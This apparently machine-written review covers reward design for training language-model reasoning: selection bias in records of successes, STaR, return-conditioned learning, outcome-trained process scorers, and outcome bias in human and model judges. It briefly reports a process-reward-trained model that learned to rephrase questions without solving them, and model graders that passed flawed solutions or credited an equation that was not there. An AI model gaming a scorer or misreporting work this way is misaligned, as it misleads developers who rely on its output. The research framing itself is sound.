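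The choice of comparison group can introduce the bias into a gated reward. Tan and colleagues compute their reasoning advantage over the correct attempts only. If careful attempts score 1 and careless ones 0, the average among the 75 successes is 0.67. Successes with the theorem average 0.5, so the reasoning advantage discourages recalling the theorem, although recalling it never made an attempt less careful. The correctness advantage encourages recalling it and is stronger, but with equal weights and no rescaling, the reasoning advantage cancels two thirds of that effect. An ordinary gated reward avoids the problem because it compares each attempt with the whole group. With a bonus weight of $b$, attempts with the theorem earn $1 + 0.5b$ on average and the others $0.5 + 0.5b$, so recalling the theorem raises the average reward by 0.5 whatever the value of $b$.

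### Why successful firms make risk look good

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, applied the same reasoning to business advice. Krakovsky (2004) reports that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that people would also need those qualities to fail spectacularly.

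In his account, firms with risky strategies tend to do either very well or very badly, while cautious firms end up near the average. The worst performers go out of business or change course, and information about what they did becomes scarce. Among the firms that remain, risk-taking is correlated with high performance, even if it has no effect on average performance across all the firms that ever started.

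A record of only successes can make risk look good even when it lowers average performance. Suppose cautious firms score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and risky firms score 50 with a standard deviation of 15. About 2.3% of the risky firms score above 80, against 0.003% of the cautious ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a book about firms that scored above 80 would be almost entirely about risky firms, even though they score lower on average. Poorly informed decisions can also look good in such a record, because their results often vary more than those of well-informed ones.

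A later model by Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) explains why the very top performers may not be the most skilled. As *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes it, performance depends on skill and on a process that amplifies early success, such as word of mouth. Among people who have already survived several rounds of selection, skill varies little but the strength of the amplification varies a lot. The most extreme successes therefore go mainly to people whose early luck was strongly amplified, while the people with the highest average skill rank slightly lower. Among 8,297 acts in the American singles charts from 1980 to 2008, those that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40 and 45 on average. The acts whose next single was predicted to chart highest had peaked between 22 and 30.

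A result of this kind does not require amplified luck. In a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of the survivors first rises and then falls as selection continues, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

Imitating successful people can still be a good rule because, as Liu and Tsay point out, they are often better as well as luckier. Denrell's argument about risk also applies to only some AI training. All correct answers to a mathematics problem count the same, so a risky method and a cautious one that each succeed 30% of the time contribute equally to the record. The argument applies better where a developer ranks attempts on a graded scale, such as the speed of a program, and keeps the best few.

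### A checking habit that looks harmful

When answers are either right or wrong, differences in problem difficulty are more likely to cause trouble. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The model solves 90% of the easy problems and checks its answer in 20% of its attempts on them. It solves 10% of the hard problems and checks its answer in 80% of its attempts on them. Checking has no effect on success within either class. The counts for 1,000 attempts are as follows.

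| | Attempts | Checked | Successes | Checked successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 100 | 450 | 90 |
| Hard | 500 | 400 | 50 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 130 |

The model checks in 50% of all attempts, but in only 26% of the successes. Checked attempts succeed 26% of the time and unchecked ones 74%, so checking looks harmful in the pooled data. This is confounding rather than Berkson's paradox, because difficulty influences both checking and success. Keeping only the successes removes most of the attempts at hard problems, which make up half of all attempts but only a tenth of the successes.

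An imitator that can't tell easy problems from hard ones will check 26% of the time on both. That does no harm here, since checking is useless by assumption. But suppose that on hard problems the model succeeds 12% of the time when it checks and 2% when it doesn't, so that its overall success rate on them is still 10%. Checking then makes success six times as likely on half of the problems, but it appears in only 28% of all successes. An imitator that checked at this rate would solve fewer than 5% of the hard problems, less than half the original model's rate. If it then imitated its own successes, its checking rate would rise only to about 30% after one round.

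A learner that can tell the classes apart is not misled, because it copies the 80% rate of checking in successful attempts at hard problems only when the problem is hard. It has just 50 examples to learn this rate from, compared with 450 for the easy class.

Those numbers matter because a model uses the same weights for both classes. If a new model starts out checking half the time on every problem and is trained on the 500 successes, the easy successes pull its checking rate toward 20% and the hard ones pull it toward 80%. Because there are nine times as many easy successes, the model will probably check less on hard problems too until it learns to distinguish the two classes. By contrast, the model that produced the attempts already checks at the two rates found in the record, so training on its own successes has nothing to correct.

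Comparing attempts at the same problem also removes the distortion, because difficulty is the same for all of them. On an easy problem, checked and unchecked attempts both succeed 90% of the time, so GRPO gives checking no credit or blame on average. Gated training with GRPO therefore should not make a model check less just because checking is more common on hard problems. This risk is greater for methods that pool successes across problems.

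### Imitation of successful attempts

The best-known of these methods is the Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It starts with a few worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question, then trains on the reasoning that led to the right answer. The improved model then repeats the process. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger.

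Zelikman and colleagues show that the filter approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model takes one small step on its own fresh samples, the two methods agree on average, and the checking example would not mislead it. *STaR*, however, takes many steps on the same batch and restarts each round from the original model, which did not write the later solutions. It also generates only one attempt per question in each round, so it cannot compare attempts at the same question.

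The loop eventually stopped solving new problems, because failed attempts gave it no training signal. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the right answer to each question it had failed and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and trained on the result as if the model had found it unaided. This puts hard problems back into the record, but the model already had the answer when it wrote the reasoning, so the reasoning shows what a finished solution looks like and not how to search for one.

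The method also assumes that reasoning with a right answer tends to be better than reasoning with a wrong one. The difference shrinks as answers become easier to guess. Suppose 20% of attempts are sound and always right, and the rest are unsound. If unsound attempts reach the right answer 2% of the time, as they might when the answer is a number, 93% of the kept reasoning is sound. If they are right half the time, as on true-or-false questions, only 33% is sound.

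*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) tested the method on logic questions that were easy to guess. Training a 13-billion-weight model on all the reasoning that had reached right answers brought no meaningful improvement. In an invented example, this filter still raises the share of sound reasoning from 20% to 33%, so one would expect some gain from the arithmetic alone. The model did improve with a tool that limits formal steps to valid deductions, because the filter could then check the reasoning as well as the answer.

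*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) keeps the filter and proposes extending the loop from ordinary solution steps to the strategies a model uses to find a solution. Selection looks like it could matter a good deal here, because strategies such as backtracking, like the checks in the example, probably occur most on hard problems. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses *STaR* as its main baseline and criticizes it for putting accuracy first in a way that often badly harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. That is consistent with training on a record of successes alone, which has no examples of reasoning that looked convincing but turned out wrong.

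### Asking for a high return

Other methods keep the failures but label every attempt with its result. The model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward, or return, that the attempt went on to earn. A user then asks for a high return, and the model chooses actions like those in attempts that earned one. Researchers call this return-conditioned learning, and Decision Transformer is the best-known example.

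*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a small gambling game to show how learning from a record of successes can go wrong. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. A third action is also a losing gamble. The recorded player chose each action a third of the time. Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble and won. A model asked for a return of 1 copies this mixture and earns −0.17 on average, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data would not help, because the gamble's losses are labelled with a return of −6 and so are left out of the attempts the model copies.

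Paster and colleagues prove more generally that a model trained this way can reliably reach a target only if selecting the attempts that reached it leaves the behaviour of the environment unchanged. The gambling game doesn't meet this condition, because the gamble always wins in the selected attempts. To fix this, they group attempts so that the groups contain no information about luck, and label each attempt with its group's average return. This method scored 1.0 on the gambling game, against −0.02 for ordinary return-conditioning, and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, against 0.57.

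Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the learned policy as a reweighting of the old one:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded player took action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(g \mid s, a)$ is how often that action led to the requested return $g$. An action can therefore be common in the new policy because it works or because the recorded player took it often. Suppose a good method succeeds 90% of the time but appears in 10% of attempts, while a bad method succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the rest. Both produce the same number of successes, so the new policy, which imitates those successes, uses each method half the time. Its success rate is 50%, up from the recorded player's 18% but below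 the 90% it would get by always using the good method.

If the imitator then collects new attempts and imitates the successes among them, it uses the good method 90% of the time and succeeds in 82% of attempts, which closes most of the gap. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) proves that repeating this process reaches the best policy when there is one desired outcome, new data in every round and exact updates, so luck alone does not prevent imitation of successes from working.

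Their own counterexamples have a different cause, similar to the one in the checking example. A learner that pools experience from several tasks first averages its behaviour across them, then favours the actions that worked. The averaging can lower performance more than the second step raises it, and in one of their examples performance fell by 13%. In a navigation test where the learner had to reach one goal nine times as often as the other, it learned a nearly optimal route only to the frequent goal. Correcting for the averaging improved results by a median of 3% on standard benchmarks, but by 149% and 62% on versions with unbalanced actions and unbalanced goals, respectively. A training set with many solvable problems and few hard ones is unbalanced in a similar way.

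The proofs about luck apply less to a model whose written solutions are checked against an answer key, because adding a sentence to a text has a predictable result and the key gives the same verdict every time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, under those conditions, return-conditioning finds the best policy if the data include attempts with the best possible return and the user asks for that return. This guarantee does not cover an agent that searches the web or talks to people, or a model whose answers go to an inconsistent judge. Even with an answer key, luck matters again when the problem changes. A solution whose two errors cancel will be right every time the model repeats it on the same problem, but will probably be wrong on the next one.

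Brandfonbrener and colleagues found another weakness that doesn't depend on luck. Even with unlimited data, return-conditioned methods generally cannot join the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another. They learn little from the sound opening of a failed attempt because it is labeled with the return of the whole attempt.

### Process scorers trained on outcomes

A process scorer could supply the missing information about individual steps, but many process scorers are themselves trained on outcomes. Human labels for every step are expensive, so developers often cut a solution off partway, have a model finish it several times, and record how often it gets the right answer. The scorer learns to predict that frequency, so it rates steps by how likely they are to lead to success.

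In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) defend this definition. In their view, a process reward should help a model find right answers, and a repetitive or even incorrect step can sometimes do that. They object only to using the chance of success itself as the score. In one of their examples, a step lowers the chance from 60% to 55%, and a step in another attempt raises it from 30% to 50%. Scoring each step by the resulting chance ranks the harmful step higher. They therefore reward the change in the chance, which would be −5 percentage points for the first step and +20 for the second.

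The result depends on which model finishes the solutions. If it is the model in training, rewarding the change in the chance of success gives the same average update as outcome-only training. A much stronger model is no better, because it succeeds from almost any partial solution. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations $4x + 3y = 25$ and $7x + 6y = 49$. The model in training writes a correct elimination step in one attempt and a false equation in another, and fails after both. A strong solver detects the false equation and succeeds after both. Only a solver of intermediate ability succeeds after the correct step and fails after the false one. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on the chance of success under strong solvers, it learned to rephrase the question without ever solving it.

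With well-chosen solvers, training with this kind of reward needed about a sixth as much data as outcome-only training. The reward is additive, so it encourages a step that makes progress even if the attempt later fails.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, connect steps to outcomes in a different way, which they call Conditional Reward Modeling. Their scorer estimates $h(t)$, the chance that step $t$ is the first to make a correct answer unreachable. The chance that an attempt of $T$ steps ends correctly is then a product, and the reward for each step is its logarithmic share:

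$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1 - h(t)\big), \qquad r_t = \log\big(1 - h(t)\big)$$

The scorer gives a penalty of 0.01 to a step with a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, and 0.69 to a step with a 50% chance. In reinforcement learning, it did about as well as an answer key, while other scorers gave higher rewards as accuracy fell. Its training data mark the first step that ruined a failed attempt, but when the final answer is right, the scorer is trained to treat every step as correct, even if flawed reasoning reached that answer by luck.

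PRIME, a training method from 2025, needs even less information because its scorer learns from final outcomes alone. The scorer keeps learning while the model trains. It gives every word a score, and the scores must add up to a prediction of the outcome. Many different sets of scores have the same sum, so Zhang and colleagues argue that this type of scorer leaves it unclear which step deserves the credit.

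A scorer that defines good process by its results can recognise a valid solution that looks nothing like the reference. But it doesn't measure soundness separately from results, so it will rate a flawed shortcut highly if the shortcut usually works on the training problems, and rate a sound approach poorly if the approach is too difficult for the solver to finish.

Labeling steps by sampling completions works especially poorly on hard problems. Suppose a careful step raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%. If the developer samples eight completions from before the step and eight from after it, the chance of seeing no successes is 85% before and 72% after, so the labels will usually be identical. A scorer that learns from pooled attempts and judges difficulty badly may also treat checking as a sign of likely failure, because in the checking example, checked attempts succeed 26% of the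 time and unchecked ones 74%.

Gating makes poor use of a scorer that estimates the chance of success. A successful attempt has already received its outcome reward, and the gated bonus rewards it again for having looked likely to succeed. A sound but unusual solution may get a smaller bonus than a routine one only because the solver rarely completes it. The scorer is more useful in failed attempts, where the gate discards its scores. Zhang and colleagues' scorer, for example, learns to treat the steps before the first fatal one as sound.

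## Experiments on judging a decision after its outcome is known

A judge that scores a model's reasoning is often told whether the answer was right, or can work it out. Psychologists have studied people in the same position since the 1970s and usually find that people rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. There are fewer experiments on model judges, and they are more recent.

### Baron and Hershey's experiments

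The standard demonstration of outcome bias is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). A bad outcome is often fair evidence against a decision, since a patient's death may mean that the surgeon overlooked something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey told participants everything the decider had known, including the probabilities, and then added the outcome. Any effect the outcome still had on their ratings of the decision would be a bias.

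In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over all seven pairs of cases, the gap was 0.70. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect.

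Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven still showed the bias, as did all four students who said they had ignored the outcomes.

Participants might suspect that a physician knows more than the description includes, so another experiment used gambles. A man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Participants learned that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that the man knew nothing they didn't. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected ratings when he turned it down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

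The effect was smaller when 29 people predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, how competent a physician would be in future. They knew that hospital staff, not the physician, carried out the operation. A bad outcome lowered the prediction by 3.4 points, even after Baron and Hershey excluded everyone who thought outcomes should count.

In the last experiment, the bias led people to trust the worse decision-maker. A fellow student chooses which of two decks to draw a card from, and a red card wins $20 for both the student and the participant. One deck is half red, and the other, the "mystery deck", has an unknown mix. The student draws from the mystery deck first and then switches to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck is short of red cards, but it is a mistake after a red card. Of the participants who saw the student win both times,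 and whose student had therefore switched by mistake, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of those who saw two losses, where switching made sense, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

Attention seems to explain part of the effect. A death on the operating table brings the risk of surgery to mind, and participants gave more weight to arguments that fitted the outcome. But this pattern appeared in only some of the cases, so it can't explain the whole effect.

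### Larger samples and moral judgments

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. Both gaps are much larger than in the original study, probably in part because nobody could copy an earlier rating.

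Unlike the students in 1988, these participants generally thought they should take the outcome into account, averaging more than 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). For most of them, then, the outcome effect was consistent with their own standards. Only 44 people leaned toward no, and they too rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96. The experiment had no group that saw the decision without an outcome, so it cannot show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

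*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included the same case and found average ratings of 1.66 for the success version and 0.88 for the failure version. A later round gave 1.64 and 1.04. The published wording lists risks of death of 8% and 2%, apparently for the success and failure versions respectively. If so, participants gave the lower rating to the decision with the lower risk of death.

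Outcomes also affect moral judgments. *No harm, no foul*, by Gino, Moore and Bazerman, reported six studies in which people condemned the same questionable behaviour more when it ended badly. In an earlier version of the work, described on the blog Overcoming Bias, participants also assigned more blame and wanted harsher punishment. This evidence is less secure than the evidence on decision quality. *Nameless Harmless = Blameless*, a later paper by Gino, Shu and Bazerman, reported the effect again, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce one of its results in a preregistered test. Nobes et al. (2023) did find an effect when they changed only the ending of a story. People gave the main character more blame and punishment when one character turned out to be an innocent family friend. Blame is also a less clean measure of bias. Baron and Hershey point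 out that punishing people according to the harm they cause can be sensible because it sets a clear precedent, even when the judge knows what those people knew when they acted.

### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a series of events had ended and asked them what probability others would give that ending if they didn't know it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

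Hindsight bias changes the judge's estimate of the odds, whereas outcome bias changes the rating of the decision even when the odds are fixed. Baron and Hershey stated the bypass patient's 8% risk of death to keep hindsight bias, which might have made the death seem likelier, out of their results. In ordinary life, the two biases can add up. Suppose a judge reads a well-planned program that failed because of an obscure bug. Hindsight bias would make the bug look obvious, and outcome bias would lower the mark for the plan even if the judge agreed that hardly anyone would have predicted the bug.

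Language models seem prone to hindsight bias too. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a replication of a legal responsibility study in which models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites similar shifts in models that compared clinical timelines.

### When a bad outcome is fair evidence

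Judging a decision by its outcome is reasonable when the judge can't see the whole process. Baron and Hershey accepted this from the start, and returned to it in *Judgment by outcomes*, a 1992 note on when the practice is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised other experiments for failing to establish that the practice was a bias. Lipshitz answered that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias.

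A short calculation shows the difference. Suppose that 80% of a hospital's decisions to operate are sound, and that patients die after 10% of the sound decisions and 40% of the unsound ones. For a reviewer who knows only that a patient died, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{death}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = 0.5$$

The reviewer should lower the rating from 80% to 50%. But if the reviewer has the complete file and can see that the decision was sound given everything known at the time, the 0.8 becomes 1 and the 0.2 becomes 0. The answer is then 1 whatever the death rates are, and this patient was one of the 10% who die after a sound decision.

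The economist Bengt Holmström proved a related result about pay in 1979, now called the informativeness principle. An employer can't observe a worker's effort $a$ but can observe two signals of it, $x$ and $y$. The best contract ignores $y$ only if $y$ carries no information about effort beyond what $x$ already carries, which means that the joint probability of the signals splits into two factors:

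$$f(x, y \mid a) = g(x, y)\,h(x \mid a)$$

If a scorer could judge the quality of the written reasoning perfectly, the result would add no information about that quality. Real scorers can't, so they should give the result some weight.

Holmström argues that pay has to vary with signals of effort to discourage slacking, even if the employer can predict exactly how hard the worker will try under a given contract. Similarly, a developer can give a failed attempt no process reward to discourage fluent bluffing, without believing that the attempt's reasoning was bad. This is probably the best defence of a gate. But by the same principle, if the process scores of failed attempts carry any information about the quality of the reasoning, the best contract would generally use it, and a gate doesn't.

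In mathematics, a wrong answer is unusually strong evidence of an error in the solution, because a model that reads the problem correctly and takes only valid steps must reach the right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found hardly any wrong answers with sound reasoning on mathematics problems. A judge that refuses to call a failed mathematics solution fully sound is therefore not biased.

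However, a wrong answer doesn't show how much of the reasoning is bad. Suppose each solution has 20 steps, each step has an independent 98% chance of being right, and any wrong step ruins the answer. About a third of the solutions fail, and those contain 18.8 correct steps on average. A process score equal to the share of correct steps should therefore fall only from 1.00 for a success to 0.94 for an average failure.

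### Model judges that know the answer

A clean test for model judges would present the same sound reasoning twice, once labeled as having led to a right answer and once to a wrong one. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done exactly this. The question is practical because in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), for example, the judge receives the correct answer along with the reasoning it rates for coherence and usefulness.

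The closest evidence is about lucky successes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of model judges, meaning that they ignore flawed steps and judge only the final result. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right answer, for instance by shuffling the steps or deleting an essential one. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, but GPT-5 detected a flaw in only 51.6% of the damaged solutions. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, detected one in 83.4%. When the answer was also wrong, every model detected a flaw at least 97.4% of the time.

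In one damaged solution, the writer used invented jargon such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to assert that a man had 20 toy trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the writer with an equation that does not appear in the solution. People graded better relative to their own ability to solve the problems. In a test on easier problems, 195 adults solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions.

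Sun and colleagues tested whether a wrong final answer changes a model's verdict on the same reasoning. For four models with public weights, they collected the damaged solutions that each model had accepted as valid, added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning alone. Depending on the model, between 51% and 87% of the verdicts changed to invalid. But the reasoning was already flawed, so the new verdicts were more accurate than the old ones. Changing the answer also adds a real error, because the answer no longer follows from the steps. The experiment shows how strongly the answer influences the verdict, but not how a judge would treat a careful attempt that failed.

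There is similar evidence for judges of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), giving such a judge access to the outcome substantially changed how well its scores separated good attempts from bad ones, while revealing the reference solution or hiding the raw output of the agent's tools made little difference. The paper also tested whether scores from judges that did not know the outcome helped predict a hidden result once the visible outcome and the cost were known. Scores from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters did not measurably improve the prediction, but scores from one with 32 billion did. This is discouraging for developers who use a small judge in a gated reward, because the gate uses process scores only where the outcome is already known.

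Later events can also give a judge information it should use. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had a judge score 2,849 actions from 167 attempts, first with only the history up to each action and then with more and more of what followed. In one household task, the agent had to heat a mug before putting it in a cabinet. The judge had to see the whole attempt to recognise how the heating depended on earlier steps. Hiding everything that came after an action would remove outcome bias, but it would also remove information that helps the judge understand the action.

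Nakayashiki kept the decision fixed and let chance alone decide the outcome, as Baron and Hershey had done with the roulette wheel. The study tested the lessons that models write for themselves after a task, instead of asking for ratings. Some agents store these lessons and read them before the next task. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could use a tool that worked 80–93% of the time or one that worked 50–70%. A model read about an attempt in which the better tool failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next attempt.

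Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was much smaller in tasks where the record stated that failures were independent. In the other tasks, the failure could reasonably suggest that the better tool had just broken. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 called the failure "expected variance".

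Lucky successes had almost no such effect. After the worse tool had happened to work, the fresh session chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Sun and colleagues saw the reverse, with judges whose main weakness was leniency toward flawed work with a right answer. The results may differ because the session could read directly from the record which tool was better, whereas finding a flaw in a solution takes work that a judge can skip once it has seen the right answer.

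### How a gate compares with a biased judge

Developers choose a gate on purpose, so it isn't an error of judgment, but its effect on a careful attempt that fails is the same as an extremely biased judge's. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings of the physician's decision in the experiment by Aiyer and colleagues were 0.80 after a success and 0.58 after a failure. Even when the patient died, participants thought, on average, that the physician had made a slightly better choice than the alternative. A gate would lower the credit from 0.80 after a success to zero after a failure.

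A judge model that knows the answer can add a second bias, inside the process score. The gate discards the process scores of failed attempts, so harshness toward them doesn't affect the reward, but leniency toward successes does. Suppose a judge would give careful successes 1.0 and lucky ones 0.2 if it ignored the answer. Suppose also that the right answer leads it to give full marks to 48% of the lucky ones, the share of damaged solutions that GPT-5 passed. Lucky successes then average 0.58, and the extra reward for careful reasoning falls by about half.

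If a judge marks down every careful but failed attempt because the answer is wrong, an additive reward behaves more like a gated one, even though the developer chose an additive reward to give such attempts credit.

Warnings may not help much. Most of the students Baron and Hershey questioned knew that outcomes shouldn't count but showed the bias anyway. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied a related problem, in which a judge sees an earlier score before giving its own. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence in the case it tested. Nakayashiki had slightly more success by adding three sentences that told the model to consider whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. This cut how often the model chose the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that also let the model say that nothing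 needed to change cut the rate to 3.1%.

An alternative is to hide the answer from the judge, which should work on problems the judge can't solve. On easier problems, the judges in the study by Sun and colleagues often found the solution themselves and then compared answers, so hiding the answer won't hide the outcome from a capable judge.

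## Studies of people whose rewards depend on outcomes

A model in training is like the physician in Baron and Hershey's bypass case, who is affected by the ratings. Psychologists and economists have studied how people in that position behave, often by varying what they are held accountable for. Under outcome accountability, people are judged only on their results, while under process accountability they are judged on how they reached a decision, regardless of the result.

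### Accountability for process or for results

Most early experiments favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had participants judge other people's attitudes. They explained that outcome accountability adds an incentive but no guidance, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) cites their work as evidence that answering for outcomes dampens complex thinking. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists it among the studies in which accountability improved the calibration of probability estimates under some conditions.

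The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people estimated a quantity from several cues. In simple tasks the cues add up. For example, a used car loses a fixed amount of value for each year of age and each thousand miles. In complex tasks the effect of one cue depends on another, as when a drug helps only patients who don't take a second drug. Process accountability consistently improved judgments in the simple tasks, but the advantage did not extend to the complex ones. Their explanation is that having to justify a judgment improves explicit, cue-by-cue analysis but not judgments based on remembered examples.

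Later results are mixed. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports a null result in its title. van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, found that decisions were better with a focus on process. Chang and colleagues also cite a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed.

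### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang and colleagues thought that the earlier experiments were too short and involved too little chance. They recruited 1,850 people to forecast world events for ten months, on up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015. Everyone took a 90-minute course in forecasting guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned forecasters to be held accountable for outcomes, process or both, and to work alone or in a team.

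The outcome group received Brier scores, which add up the squared errors of a probability forecast and run from 0 (perfect) to 2. The process group received a score out of 100. Half was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half was based on ratings by trained forecasters, who read the written reasoning without seeing the probability. The hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

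| Group | People | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led to an updated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 619 | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 622 | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 609 | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate. Among individual forecasters, its lead over the process group was small; there was no gap on early questions, but one grew over the season. The hybrid group kept pace with the outcome group throughout. A separate group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for its comparison group, though Chang and colleagues caution that the two groups were not well matched.

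The process score did affect what people wrote. Readers changed their forecasts more often after reading explanations from the process and hybrid groups, but when they did, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. The process score also didn't make people more persistent. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed in the tournament, compared with 86% of the outcome group.

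Forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were also more accurate, and this link was equally strong in all three groups. This suggests that the process group was not just following the guidelines superficially. Chang and colleagues think that people learned things from outcomes that the guidelines had missed. They concede that better guidelines might have changed the result.

The hybrid score was an additive reward, so a well-argued forecast kept its process credit even when it turned out to be wrong. The tournament therefore cannot show how forecasters would have responded if process credit had depended on being right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a handbook chapter, notes that most real accountability systems mix process and outcome accountability, but a mixed system may or may not keep process credit after a bad result.

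The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards forecasters for reporting their uncertainty accurately. Suppose an event has a 75% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 75% scores 0.125 if it happens and 1.125 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.375. One who says 100% scores 0 or 2, for an average of 0.5. The overconfident forecaster gets the better score three times out of four but has a worse average. A model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not penalized for overconfidence, so good calibration under outcome accountability in the tournament is little evidence that such a model would be well calibrated.

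The benefit may also need moderate noise and plenty of feedback. In the 2017 dissertation *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, accountability generally did not improve judgments on highly random tasks and sometimes made them worse.

### Punishment for bad luck when effort is visible

The forecasters' scores followed fixed formulas, but many people's rewards depend on how someone else reacts to a result. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, studied this by having 266 students play a game for real money.

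A "principal" starts with $7 and one winning number on a six-sided die, and wins $6 if a winning number comes up. An "agent" starts with $13 and can buy the principal up to four more winning numbers at $0.50 each. The principal always sees how many numbers the agent bought, and can then reduce the agent's earnings by up to $4, paying $0.25 for each $1. Once the agent has bought numbers, the result depends only on the die, so a loss gives the principal no new information about the agent's effort.

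Principals still punished agents for bad luck. When principals saw the roll before choosing a punishment, a win lowered the punishment by $0.67 and each number the agent had bought lowered it by $0.36, so a losing roll raised the punishment about as much as buying two fewer numbers. When principals chose before seeing the roll, each number bought lowered the punishment by $0.57. The difference between $0.36 and $0.57 is only marginally significant.

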